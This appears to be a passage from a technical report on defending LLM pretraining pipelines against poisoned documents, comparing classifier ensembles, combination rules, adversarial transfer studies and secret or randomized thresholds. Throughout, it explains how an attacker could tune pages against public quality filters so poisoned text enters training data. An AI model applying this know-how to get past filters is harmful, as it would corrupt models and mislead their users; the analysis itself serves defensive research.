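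This arithmetic keeps the thresholds fixed, so the any-may-admit ensemble is also more lenient overall. A developer could tighten its thresholds, or loosen those of the all-must-admit ensemble, until both keep 80% of good text. Suppose that the scores of good and evading documents follow two bell curves of equal width and that the classifiers err independently. A pair in which either classifier may admit a document then passes about 31% of evading documents, and a pair in which both must admit it passes about 32%, compared with 40% for a single classifier. At equal retention, the choice of rule therefore makes almost no difference to untuned documents, but the first pair passes all documents tuned to get past one of its classifiers, while the second passes about 56% of them.

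### Letting the highest score decide

The best-known ensemble in a real pretraining pipeline uses the any-may-admit rule, for reasons unrelated to attacks. In *Nemotron-CC*, which describes a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) argue that the filters behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM leave too little text to train a model on 15 trillion tokens.

They combined three classifiers. One is DCLM's public fastText classifier. The other two follow the FineWeb-Edu design, but each learned from a different language model's grades of the same pages. Each classifier ranks every document in the crawl and sorts them into twenty equal groups, from 0 for the lowest-scoring 5% to 19 for the highest-scoring 5%. The final score is

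final score = max(group from classifier 1, group from classifier 2, group from classifier 3)

A document in the top group of one classifier gets a final score of 19 even if the other two rank it at the bottom. Keeping every document above some final score amounts to applying the any-may-admit rule with the same relative threshold for each classifier.

Combining the classifiers gave the developer about twice as much good text with no loss of quality. In a comparison on 13 crawls, the three classifiers alone labelled 9%, 11% and 14% of the text as high quality, and the ensemble labelled 25%. The ensemble would have labelled about 30% if the classifiers had chosen independently, and 14% if the largest selection had contained the other two. The team then trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. The model trained on the ensemble's selection averaged 59.4 over ten benchmarks,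 and those trained on the single classifiers' selections averaged between 58.0 and 58.4.

This rule also helps attackers, because a page needs a high rank from only one classifier. All three classifiers are public, so an attacker can score a page with each and target the one that is easiest to fool. The ensemble therefore passes at least as many evading documents as its weakest member does at the same threshold. Zhang and colleagues found that DCLM's classifier passed Poison Fountain text more often than ordinary English pages. Under this rule, adding two stricter classifiers would not have removed any of the text it passed. Nobody has published an evasion test of the Nemotron-CC ensemble.

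Two other features of the pipeline make a high score more valuable to an attacker. First, the pipeline applies the usual rules on form only to lower-quality documents, because Su and colleagues found that the rules removed 18% of the text that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated as high quality. This change raised a model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 54.1 to 57.5. But it also lets a page with a high enough score skip those rules, and in tests by Zhang and colleagues, such rules removed most of the poisoned text that the pipelines caught. Second, a language model rewrites high-quality documents as summaries, lists of facts, question-and-answer pairs and other versions, about 1.5 trillion tokens in all, so a false claim in one highly rated page could enter the training data in several wordings.

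In practice, the rule's leniency depends on how far down the ranking a developer keeps documents. The team tested the documents at each of the twenty final scores in the later part of a training run, then grouped the scores into five quality levels.

| Quality level | Final scores | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| High | 19 | 12.6% |
| Medium-high | 18 | 11.5% |
| Medium | 12 to 17 | 46.2% |
| Medium-low | 7 to 11 | 20.4% |
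| Low | 0 to 6 | 9.2% |

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the report on a later NVIDIA model, describes adding newer crawls with the same recipe and training on the top three quality levels. A document reaches the medium level if any one classifier ranks it in the top 40%. As in the worked example, three independent classifiers that each pass 40% would together pass 78.4%. The top three levels hold about 70% of the tokens, so a quality filter that keeps all three can do little against an attacker.

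Other developers inherit the rule when they use the data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists the original Nemotron-CC among its sources, with three passes over the high level, one over the medium-high level and none over the medium level. This is stricter, but a page still needs only one of the three classifiers to rank it in the top 10%.

### Requiring agreement

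One remedy would be to require the classifiers to agree. Figures from Su and colleagues suggest how many documents this would exclude. In one crawl from 2021, they compared the documents that two public classifiers, FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's, rated as high quality.

| Rated high quality by | Documents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both classifiers | 1,152,821 | 10.1% |
| FineWeb-Edu's only | 4,022,294 | 35.4% |
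| DCLM's only | 6,184,540 | 54.4% |

Requiring both would discard about 90% of the documents that either one admits. A developer who already used DCLM's classifier and added FineWeb-Edu's as a second hurdle would lose 84% of the current selection. The reverse choice would lose 78%. (FineWeb-Edu's classifier is not in the final Nemotron-CC ensemble, for licensing reasons, so the table describes a related pair.)

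The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers favour different parts of the web. When websites are ranked by how many documents each classifier selected from them, the two top-thousand lists share only 368 sites. Britannica and NASA rank high on FineWeb-Edu's list, while IMDb and a fan fiction archive rank high on DCLM's. A page of film facts that fails the educational test may still be good text, but a rule that keeps only the pages every classifier accepts would discard it.

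Classifiers can also disagree for reasons that have even less to do with quality, such as a document's language. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, ran ten public classifiers on about three million documents from a 2024 crawl and compared the median scores of English and non-English websites. DCLM's classifier gave non-English sites a median of 0.29 and English sites 0.0005, while one of the Nemotron-CC classifiers scored English sites higher, at 0.49 against 0.37. Both were trained on English examples, so their scores for other languages are probably arbitrary. Su and colleagues compared only text that had passed an English filter, so language explains little of the low overlap they found. But a developer who measured disagreement on a mixed-language crawl could mistake disagreement caused by language for protection against evasion.

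A developer can avoid most of the loss by choosing classifiers that rarely disagree. Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025), in *Judging Quality Across Languages*, present JQL, a filter for 35 European languages. Three language models, Gemma, Mistral and Llama, graded web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and the team trained one small network, called a head, to predict each model's grades. All three heads read the same vector from the same embedding model, which the team left unchanged. The rule is

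keep a document if s_Gemma > q_Gemma and s_Mistral > q_Mistral and s_Llama > q_Llama

Here s is a head's score for the document and q is a percentile of that head's own scores, the 60th in one version and the 70th in the other. The percentiles are necessary because Gemma's head gives higher scores than Mistral's, and Mistral's gives higher scores than Llama's, so a fixed cut-off of 3 would be lenient for one head and strict for another.

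The heads nevertheless rank documents in nearly the same order, with a correlation above 0.87. The amount of text that survives also suggests they act almost as one classifier. Three independent heads would together keep 6.4% of documents at the 60th percentile and 2.7% at the 70th, a ratio of 0.42. Three identical heads would keep 40% and 30%, a ratio of 0.75. The actual ratio, measured in tokens, was about 0.8.

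That agreement makes the rule practical. Ali and colleagues compared JQL with the rules on form used to filter FineWeb's multilingual dataset. Across 13 languages, the looser version of JQL kept 4.8% more tokens than those rules, and 2-billion-parameter models trained on the result scored 4.6% higher on benchmarks at the end of training. The stricter version kept 15.8% fewer tokens and raised scores by 7.2%. In a separate test on Spanish, requiring all three heads to agree gave a better model than using the Gemma or Llama head alone at the same percentile. But the ensemble is also stricter than a single head at the same percentile, so the test can't separate the benefit of agreement from the benefit of stricter filtering.

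The same agreement is a weakness against an attacker. A document that shifts the shared vector in the right direction will probably raise all three scores, since that vector is the heads' only input. In the formula, c is close to 1 for ordinary documents, and there is no obvious reason for it to be lower for evading ones. Sharing the embedding model means the extra heads add very little computing time, because the embedding takes nearly all of it, but sharing also removes most of the security an ensemble could add. Ali and colleagues wanted to even out the quirks of individual graders and did not test evasion.

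Nemotron-CC's classifiers and JQL's heads are at opposite ends of a trade-off over how much classifiers disagree. The all-must-admit rule discards more good text when classifiers disagree, but it can stop evasion only if at least one classifier rejects a document that fools the others. The developer therefore needs classifiers that agree about good documents and disagree about evading ones. None of these studies measured disagreement about evading documents.

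### Mixed rules at a fixed amount of text

A developer can also use different rules for different parts of the ensemble. IBM's researchers did so for GneissWeb, a dataset of about 10 trillion tokens selected from FineWeb's 15 trillion. Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *GneissWeb*, combine four measurements. Two are fastText quality scores, from DCLM's classifier and from one that they trained on synthetic textbooks, stories and articles along with highly graded web pages. The third is a readability score: the number of words plus the number of words of up to three letters, divided by the number of sentences. A high value means a page is hard to read. The fourth is the number of tokens per character, which is unusually high or low in many garbled pages. The rule is

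keep a document if (DCLM score > t₁ or custom score > t₂) and (readability score < r or a < tokens per character < b)

The limits r, a and b vary by topic and are looser for science, education, technology and medicine, where good pages are often harder to read. About 51% of documents meet the conditions.

The part of the study most useful for security compares five combination rules. For each rule, the team reset the thresholds of the two fastText classifiers so that at least 10 trillion tokens remained, which makes the comparison much fairer than one at fixed thresholds. They then trained three models per rule, each with 1.4 billion parameters and on 35 billion tokens, and averaged their benchmark scores. In the table, A and B are the two fastText tests, R is the readability test and T is the test of tokens per character.

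| Keep a document if it passes | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further test (all of FineWeb) | 50.74 |
| (A or B) and R and T | 51.18 |
| At least two of (A or B), R, T | 51.19 |
| (A or B), or both R and T | 51.06 |
| (A and B) and (R or T) | 51.29 |
| (A or B) and (R or T), the GneissWeb rule | 51.66 |

The first four rules score within a quarter of a point of each other, and some of them varied by more than that between repeated runs. In a larger test, with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the GneissWeb rule scored 63.09 and the first rule 62.65. When the amount of text is fixed, the combination rule has only a small effect on model quality.

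The last two rules differ only in whether a document must pass both fastText classifiers or just one, as in the GneissWeb rule. Requiring both lowered the benchmark score by 0.37 points in Gohari and colleagues' experiment, but it could have a much larger effect on an attacker. If each of the four tests independently passed 80% of good documents and 40% of evading ones, the GneissWeb rule would keep 92% of good documents and 41% of evading ones, while the stricter rule would keep 61% and 10%. In the real comparison, the rule requiring both had looser thresholds so that it kept the same amount of text, which would make its advantage against untuned documents much smaller. But an attacker who had tuned a page against DCLM's classifier would still have to get it past a second classifier.

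The other two tests would probably do little against a careful attacker, because both measure the form of a text and ordinary fluent prose passes them. The first rule has the same weakness, although it applies three tests in a row and looks the strictest of the five, because its two extra tests are these two.

### Adding a second harm filter

Harm filters remove a document when a classifier flags it, so the combination rules look reversed when stated in terms of flags. If a flag from either classifier removes a document, it stays only when both admit it, which is the all-must-admit rule. If removal requires flags from both, the document stays when either one admits it.

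Researchers at Anthropic tested two combinations by training models on the results, which makes theirs one of the few experiments to measure what a second harm filter adds. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They first built six classifiers:

- a small language model fine-tuned on labelled harmful and harmless text
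- a large one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written description of what counts as harmful (the team also tried a second description with a different focus)
- a comparison of how predictable a document is to an ordinary model and to one fine-tuned on harmful documents, which flags text that the second model finds much easier to predict
- the same comparison with a model that had only seen harmful examples in its prompt
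- a fastText classifier
- a list of names associated with such weapons, which scores a document by how densely they occur

The team had no labelled documents to test these on, so it generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered harmless exam questions in chemistry and biology, and a version without safety training answered questions from WMDP, a test of knowledge useful for building such weapons. The prompted Sonnet classifier did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model with 0.94. The team left the list of names out of this comparison because it covers only some kinds of harm. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team used the small model to scan it and tried two additions. The list of names flagged documents in parallel, and the prompted Sonnet classifier ran as a second step, an early form of escalation to a more expensive reviewer.

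To compare the filters, the researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered text. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of documents. They repeated this at different thresholds, which gave each filter a curve: how much weapons knowledge the model lost against how much ordinary chemistry and biology it kept. The measure for multiple-choice tests counts only accuracy above guessing:

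relative score = (accuracy with filtering − 25%) / (accuracy without filtering − 25%)

Adding the list of names did not consistently improve the curve. Chen and colleagues suggest that the small model was already catching most documents containing those names. This is the case of shared decisions in the arithmetic above, where the second filter flags only what the first has flagged and so does not change the pass rate.

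The two-step filter did worse. Models trained on its output scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered text, even though the second step used the classifier with the best F1 score. The researchers' explanation is that real web pages differ from the generated answers on which they had tested the classifiers, and that a prompt may not capture a subtle definition of harm as well as labelled examples do. The combination rule may also have contributed. If the second step only rechecked documents that the first had flagged, it could return harmful documents to the training data but could not catch any that the first step had missed.

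The team therefore kept the small fine-tuned model on its own. At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so accuracy above chance fell by a third, from 8.7 to 5.8 percentage points. None of the tests of harmless abilities showed a significant drop at that threshold. Across the whole range of thresholds, filtering did not appear to harm performance on prose, code, general knowledge or natural science, and the results for mathematics were too noisy to tell.

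The experiment is good evidence that a classifier can have a high F1 score without improving an ensemble. It is weaker evidence about security, because none of the test documents were written to get past the filter. A list of names that adds nothing on ordinary web pages might still catch some documents that an attacker has tuned against the main classifier.

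## Whether differently trained classifiers fail on different documents

A second classifier can stop documents tuned against the first only if transfer is low. Transfer is the tendency of a document made to fool one classifier to fool another. Suppose an attacker revises documents until one classifier admits all of them, and a share t of these also fools a second classifier. Requiring both classifiers to admit a document then gives

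effort multiplier = 1 / t

If t is 0.2, the attacker has to place five times as many documents. If t is 0.9, the second classifier adds almost nothing.

Ensembles that average scores depend on the same thing. Suppose each of n classifiers has a random error in its score with variance σ², and the errors of any two classifiers have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is

σ² × (1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ)

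Averaging ten classifiers cuts the error variance to 10% of a single classifier's if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to 55% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, adding more classifiers cannot bring the variance below 50%.

### Errors in the labels and errors of fit

The classifiers in an ensemble can differ in their labels, training text, input features, architecture and random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. A document can evade a classifier because the labels are wrong, in that whoever graded the training examples would also have approved of the document, or because the classifier has learned an imperfect approximation of correct labels. Changing the seed, architecture or features changes the approximation. This can make the second kind of error less correlated across classifiers, but it doesn't help with documents that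 the grader would have approved of.

A language model asked to grade pages for educational value would probably give a high mark to a fluent, well-organised history lesson with the wrong date for a treaty, and a classifier trained on those marks will tend to do the same. Replacing Llama with Mistral as the grader helps only if Mistral detects the error. Such models are trained on much the same web text and receive similar grading instructions, so they probably miss many of the same errors. The three heads in JQL were trained on marks from different graders and still largely agreed, although their shared embedding model may explain this as well as the marks do.

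Benchmarks may also cause different classifiers to fail on the same documents. Developers judged the filters for DCLM, Nemotron-CC and GneissWeb by benchmark scores, which favours classifiers that rate similar documents highly, whatever their architecture. It also gives developers no reason to prefer a filter that rejects evading documents, because a few hundred of those in a corpus of billions would barely change a benchmark score.

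The tests on Poison Fountain text are weak evidence of such a blind spot in real data filters. DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu's classifiers differ in labels, training text and architecture, but both tended to score this faulty text higher than ordinary pages, FineWeb-Edu's only slightly.

Training a classifier on different text can change what it scores as good, which may help with errors in the labels as well as errors in how the classifier fits them. DCLM's classifier favours prose that resembles chatbot answers and Reddit explanations, while GneissWeb's second classifier favours prose that resembles textbooks and stories. A false lesson might resemble one kind of prose more than the other. But classifiers that favour different kinds of text also disagree about honest pages, as FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's do.

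### Which differences reduce transfer

The most systematic measurements for text concern errors of fit and come from *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2020). They trained 63 classifiers on news articles and film reviews. They then used two automatic attacks to make small wording changes that caused one classifier to err, and counted how often the others misclassified the same altered texts.

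Some classifiers are easier to fool than others, so the team set a baseline for each design by training two copies that differed only in the random seed and measuring transfer between them. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between that baseline and the transfer rate when one other factor differs.

| What differs | News, attack 1 | Reviews, attack 1 | News, attack 2 | Reviews, attack 2 |
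|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenization | 28.6 | 28.5 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 14.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Word vectors | 8.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Number of layers | 6.6 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

Tokenization, the way a classifier splits text into characters, word fragments or whole words, made the largest difference in all four columns. The other factors ranked in nearly the same order in each column. The size of the effect varied, however, and under the second attack even different tokenization lowered transfer by only three to five points. A developer therefore can't assume that a given difference in design provides a fixed amount of protection.

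By this ranking, a fastText filter and a filter built on a language model's embeddings are a promising pair. fastText works on whole words and sequences of words, while language models usually work on word fragments, and their architectures have little in common. Two heads on one embedding model share tokenization and architecture, and differ only in their final layer.

Transfer also depends on which classifier the texts were made to fool. On the news articles, 19.0% of the texts made to fool LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads word by word, also fooled models of the BERT family, which learn from large amounts of text before they learn to classify. Of the texts made to fool BERT-family models, 35.7% also fooled LSTMs. The effort multipliers, meaning the average number of such texts an attacker needs for each one that fools both, are about 5.3 and 2.8. An attacker with a copy of both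 classifiers would start from the BERT model, so 2.8 is the figure to plan with.

The results also suggest that even when filters differ, an attacker who doesn't know which ones a developer uses can improve the chance of evading them by preparing texts against several public filters. When Yuan and colleagues made texts against a small group of classifiers at once, the texts transferred much better than those made against a single one, and some texts in the study fooled all 63 classifiers.

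*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) reports that attacks transferred less often between classifiers on longer texts. Among three classifiers of film reviews averaging 215 words, 10% to 25% of the altered reviews that fooled one classifier also fooled another. The range was 32% to 51% on a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, with sentences of about eight words. Length may be part of the reason, since a long review contains more unaltered evidence, but the tasks and some of the models also differ. Even the low figures include some mistakes unrelated to the attack. BERT misjudged 9.8% of the reviews altered to fool a convolutional network and 9.1% of unaltered reviews.

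All these experiments start from a text that the classifier gets right and look for a small change that makes it fail. An author who writes a page from scratch can also exploit errors in the training labels, so these attacks would probably transfer more often between filters with similar labels.

### Training classifiers to have different weaknesses

A developer can also train the members of an ensemble together and penalize them for sharing weaknesses. *TRS* (2021) does this for image classifiers, using their gradients. For a given image, a classifier's gradient points in the direction of change that increases its error fastest, and it is large where a small change increases the error a lot. If two classifiers have similar gradients, a change that increases one's error will also increase the other's.

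Write g_F and g_G for the gradients of classifiers F and G at an image x. The first penalty is

similarity = |g_F · g_G| / (‖g_F‖ × ‖g_G‖)

This is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the gradients. It is 1 when they point in the same or opposite directions and 0 when they are at right angles, so that a tiny step that most harms F has no effect on G. Without the absolute value, training could drive the cosine to −1, where whatever harms one classifier helps the other and the two contradict each other.

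Right angles at x don't guarantee much a short distance away. The boundaries at which two classifiers change their decisions can run very close together even if the gradients are at right angles almost everywhere. The second penalty therefore looks for the steepest point in a small neighbourhood of x:

smoothness penalty = maximum of (‖g_F‖ + ‖g_G‖) over all points within distance δ of x

Keeping gradients small throughout the neighbourhood makes the classifiers change slowly, so that what holds at x also roughly holds nearby. The paper proves an upper limit on transfer that falls as the gradients become less similar and as the classifiers become smoother. The full training loss is

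average classification loss + average over all pairs of (a × similarity + b × smoothness penalty)

where a and b set the weight of each penalty.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, when the attacker has full access to the ensemble. The budget is the most the attacker may change any pixel value. AdaBoost is a standard way to build an ensemble, and DVERGE is an earlier method for training diverse ones.

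| Ensemble | One-step attack, budget 0.02 | Repeated attack, budget 0.01 | Repeated attack, budget 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 28.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| Similarity penalty only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Similarity, and smoothness at x only | 35.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| TRS | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

The similarity penalty without smoothness gave no protection against the repeated attack, which reduced accuracy to zero. With both penalties, the attack at the smaller budget succeeded on about half the images, compared with nearly all of them for AdaBoost. The success rate against DVERGE was only 1.3 times the rate against *TRS*. At the larger budget, *TRS* still failed on 85% of images, and it did worse than DVERGE under the one-step attack.

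Nobody appears to have trained data filters this way, but the first penalty would be easy to calculate for fastText. A fastText filter in effect gives each word one weight, so the direction that raises its score fastest is the same for every page. The similarity between two filters is then the cosine between their lists of weights. Reducing that similarity to zero would force the filters to score quality from largely different evidence, which would probably make each less accurate on pages that nobody has manipulated.

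### Ensembles against attackers who know about them

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) was the first systematic test of combined defences. It tested three, all for image classifiers, against adaptive attacks, and the results were discouraging.

One defence compared a classifier's answers on an image and on two simplified copies, and flagged the image if the answers differed too much. Its designers had reported 99.74% detection accuracy against attackers who were unaware of it. Warren He and colleagues first tested each simplification separately and fooled the classifier on every CIFAR-10 image they tried. One simplification raised the average change the attack needed from 0.214 to 0.945, which was still too small to see, and the other made no difference. The complete system was only slightly stronger than the better simplification alone.

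Another of the three defences combined detectors that different researchers had designed independently, which is closer to what a developer who collects public filters would have. Images needed hardly more distortion to get past all three detectors than to get past the strongest one alone. He et al. suggest that this is because images tuned against one defence often work against others.

Meng, Su and colleagues (2020), in *ATHENA*, argued that many weak defences could still work if they were diverse enough. They trained each classifier on images altered in a different way, such as by rotating, shifting or removing noise. They then combined up to 72 classifiers for handwritten digits and 22 for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes. The variety of alterations mattered more than the number of classifiers alone. On CIFAR-100, mixed ensembles made far fewer errors under most attacks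 than ensembles that used only rotations or only shifts.

Meng and colleagues report that ATHENA lowered the transfer rate by 25.82% on average for images made to fool a stand-in model. If that is a relative reduction, the multiplier is 1.35. Against an attacker with full knowledge, the ensemble's error rate was 10% to 20% below an undefended model's, except on one set of images where it did no better. Each image also took the attacker about five times as long to make. However, the full-knowledge test used a one-step attack. In later testing, the similarity penalty alone scored 56.1% against that type of attack but zero against a repeated attack.

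*CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024) tested the broader claim about diversity against adaptive attack, but did not test ATHENA itself. It used security data on network intrusions, malware and Twitter spam, with the spam represented by 25 numerical features instead of text. It compared ensembles of neural networks, ensembles of decision trees and a mixture of both. An attack that adjusted its methods to the target succeeded more than half the time against every ensemble.

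Mixing very different architectures could even make the ensemble easier to attack than a single classifier. On the intrusion data, one attack that needed only the classifier's decisions succeeded 76.6% of the time against a single neural network and 96.6% against the mixed ensemble. Decision trees were very vulnerable to that attack, and including them seems to have weakened the ensemble. Zhang, Liu and Dong had more success with adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from correctly labelled attack examples. It stopped over 95% of attacks of the kind used in training, but ordinary adversarial training gave poor protection against other kinds.

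The widest gap between a standard and an adaptive test comes from Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*. They put a small image-cleaning network in front of an existing classifier, trained that network briefly, and combined three such models into an ensemble that picked one at random for each query. On CIFAR-10, their best version kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, a widely used package of automatic attacks. That was near the top of the field. Under an attack designed with knowledge of the system, accuracy fell to 18.2%. For ensembles whose underlying classifiers had no adversarial training, it fell to almost zero.

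Boytsov and colleagues traced the false result to gradient masking. The models were as easy to fool as before, but their gradients no longer gave standard attacks a useful direction, and the random choice of model defeated the attacks that work without gradients. Attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time in the standard test and 81.8% in the adaptive one. A developer who relied on the first figure would have overestimated the attacker's work about ninefold.

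### Voting among text classifiers

In *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*, Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024) tried a simple way to make classifiers differ, which was to vary the length of the vectors that represent words. They trained ten LSTM classifiers of film reviews with vectors of 100 to 1,100 numbers and attacked each one separately. On the altered reviews, the classifier under attack was between 22% and 33% accurate, while the other nine were between 68% and 86% accurate. Majority votes of three or five classifiers were between 64% and 86% accurate.

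The paper attributes the protection to the difference in vector length, but its results leave room for doubt. If length were the cause, classifiers of similar lengths should share more weaknesses than classifiers of very different lengths. Reviews made to fool the classifier with vectors of length 900 left the one with length 950 at 75% accuracy, the one with length 1,000 at 82% and the one with length 100 at 81%, so similar lengths didn't consistently mean lower accuracy. The experiment didn't compare classifiers with equal vector lengths and different seeds, so retraining alone might explain most of the effect. The votes also did no better than a single classifier that the attacker hadn't targeted, and nobody attacked the vote itself. The pattern was much weaker on tweets, where the classifier under attack scored 56% to 67% and the votes scored 68% to 74%.

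In December 2025, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, combined an ensemble with rewriting. A language model first rewrites a post several times without changing its meaning. The detector scores the original and all the rewritten versions, and the average decides. The idea is that a wording chosen to fool the detector is unlikely to survive rewriting. The ensemble version does this with five detectors, BERT and four relatives of it. These are the success rates of four existing attacks on a set of tweets labelled as rumour or not:

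| Detector | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 56.9% | 58.3% | 43.6% | 75.0% |
| BERT with rewriting | 16.0% | 16.4% | 23.3% | 31.9% |
| Five detectors with rewriting | 12.1% | 15.2% | 15.0% | 19.7% |

For the most successful attack, rewriting gives a multiplier of 2.3, and the four extra detectors give a further multiplier of 1.6. For the second attack, the extra detectors add almost nothing. The five detectors have closely related architectures, which may limit how much they can add. Chai and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the probability of a correct decision, and this bound rises with the number of detectors. Their formula adds up the detectors' separate variances and has no term for correlation, which is equivalent to setting ρ to zero in the formula for averaged scores.

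The team assumed an attacker who knows the detector, but none of the four attacks was designed against this ensemble. The method would also be hard to afford for pretraining data, because a language model would have to rewrite each page several times, which would cost far more than the whole Olmo 3 filtering run.

In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, an LSTM misclassified 15.1% of the adversarial texts made against a convolutional network, and BERT misclassified 9.8%. Chai and colleagues cite the paper to show that ensembles are vulnerable to transfer, but they mistake the two models' accuracies on those texts, 84.9% and 90.2%, for the attacks' success rates. The original result is therefore much more favourable to ensembles than the citation suggests.

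*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, September 2026) shows how much the combination rule matters once the classifiers are diverse. Its ensembles combined text-message spam detectors that differ in architecture and tokenization, the two factors that ranked highest in 2020, and included an adversarially trained detector. Under three kinds of manipulation, the ensemble caught 94.9% to 99.7% of spam when a minority of the detectors was enough to flag a message, but as little as 5.1% when all seven detectors in an ensemble had to agree. For a data filter, flagging on a minority vote is close to requiring every classifier to admit a document.

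The better protection also blocked more legitimate messages. Salman and colleagues therefore recommend different settings for bank messages and login codes, where a false alarm is harmful, and for traffic with a lot of marketing. They also found that the benefit of adversarial training carried over almost fully to manipulations similar to those used in training, but much less to those that worked differently. Testing on a fixed set of manipulations can't show how well the vote would hold up against someone who designs messages to get past every classifier in it.

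### The missing test on quality filters

No published study has tested an ensemble of public quality filters against an adaptive attacker. Such a test is feasible because DCLM's fastText classifier, FineWeb-Edu's classifier and the Nemotron-CC classifiers can all run on the same documents. A useful test would set the thresholds so that each rule for combining the filters keeps the same share of good text, and measure that share separately for different subjects. It would compare documents tuned against one filter with documents tuned against the whole ensemble, and include both edited pages and pages written from scratch. It should also report the attacker's time per document, since ATHENA's main effect on a fully informed attacker may have been to slow the attack.

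To be worth adding, a second classifier must stop more of the documents that fooled the first than the transfer rates above might suggest. In the figures from Su and colleagues, FineWeb-Edu's classifier keeps only 15.7% of the documents that DCLM's classifier selected. If those documents are good text, randomly discarding all but 15.7% of them would give a multiplier of 6.4. Using both classifiers would beat that only if fewer than 15.7% of the documents tuned against DCLM's classifier also fooled FineWeb-Edu's. When Yuan and colleagues measured transfer between BERT models and older architectures on news articles, every rate was between 17% and 36%. At those rates, a developer who used both filters at their published thresholds would lose most of the good text and get less protection than random discarding provides. Looser thresholds would keep more good text but make each filter easier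 to fool, and only an experiment can show which effect is larger.

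## Secret and randomized thresholds

Adding a second classifier takes computing time and discards some good text. A developer can instead hide or vary the threshold of the existing classifier, which takes almost no extra computation because the pipeline already computes the scores. An attacker who scores a page on their own machine would then not know whether the score is high enough to pass the filter.

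A developer can use one secret threshold in every filtering run, draw a new threshold at random for each run, or draw a new one at random for each document. An attacker with a single page can't tell these schemes apart, but the choice between them matters a lot to an attacker with a thousand pages.

### One page and many pages

Take a quality filter, and suppose the cut-off is equally likely to lie anywhere between a and b. A page whose score s falls in that range then has

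pass probability = (s − a) / (b − a)

If the cut-off is drawn uniformly between a and b, pages scoring below a never pass and pages scoring above b always do. With a cut-off between 0.4 and 0.6, a page scoring 0.55 passes 75% of the time and one scoring 0.5 passes half the time. The probabilities for a single page are the same under a secret threshold, but they reflect only the attacker's uncertainty, because the developer has already fixed the threshold.

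Suppose an attacker has many pages that all score 0.5. If the filter draws a random cut-off for each document, each page has a 50% chance of passing. An attacker who wants 250 documents in the training data has to place 500 on average, an effort multiplier of 2, and about 555 to be 99% sure. If the filter draws one cut-off for every page, either all the pages pass or none do. The multiplier is still 2, because it uses the average pass rate, but the attacker's chance of success stays at 50% whether they place 250 pages or 250,000.

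If the threshold is redrawn for each run, an attacker gets one chance per run. Pages that stay online get another chance at the next run, so the probability of passing at least one of k runs is 1 − (1 − pass probability)^k. An attacker who wants to corrupt any future model can therefore wait for a favourable draw, but one targeting a particular model has only a single chance. The table shows the attacker's chance of getting at least 250 of these pages past the threshold in a single run.

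| Cut-off | 500 pages, one run | 1,000 pages, one run | 1,000 pages, best of four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawn for each document | 52% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Redrawn for each run | 50% | 50% | 94% |
| One secret threshold | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The bottom row applies only while the threshold stays secret. If the developer releases the filtered dataset, the lowest score in it may reveal the threshold. If the developer draws a new threshold at random for each run, knowing the old one is useless for the next run.

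The pages in this example must differ in wording if the pipeline removes duplicates before scoring, as Olmo 3's does. If scoring came first, drawing a cut-off per document would help the attacker, because each identical copy would get its own cut-off and only one would need to pass. With ten copies, each with a 50% chance of passing, the text would get through 99.9% of the time. A developer can avoid this by deduplicating first, or by computing each draw from the text and a secret key, so that identical texts always get the same cut-off.

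### Good text lost near the cut

A randomized threshold also changes which good documents survive. Suppose 4% of good documents score between 0.4 and 0.5, another 6% score between 0.5 and 0.6, each group is evenly spread, and the rest score higher. A fixed threshold of 0.5 loses the 4%. If the filter draws a cut-off between 0.4 and 0.6 for each document, the lower group passes 25% of the time on average and the upper group 75%. The filter then loses 3% of good documents from the lower group and 1.5% from the upper one, or 4.5% in all. In general,

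extra good text lost = (share of good documents in the upper half of the band − share in the lower half) / 4

This is positive wherever good documents become more common as scores rise, as they should near a working classifier's cut-off. Evading documents that nobody has tuned become rarer as scores rise, so a random cut-off lets slightly more of them in. On untuned pages, a randomized threshold is therefore a little worse than a fixed one on both counts, and any benefit has to come from its effect on attackers who adjust their pages to the score.

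People who post comments on other people's pages have little control over the page's score, because the rest of the page largely determines it. Keeping the threshold secret or randomizing it would therefore have almost no effect on how many of their comments get through the filter.

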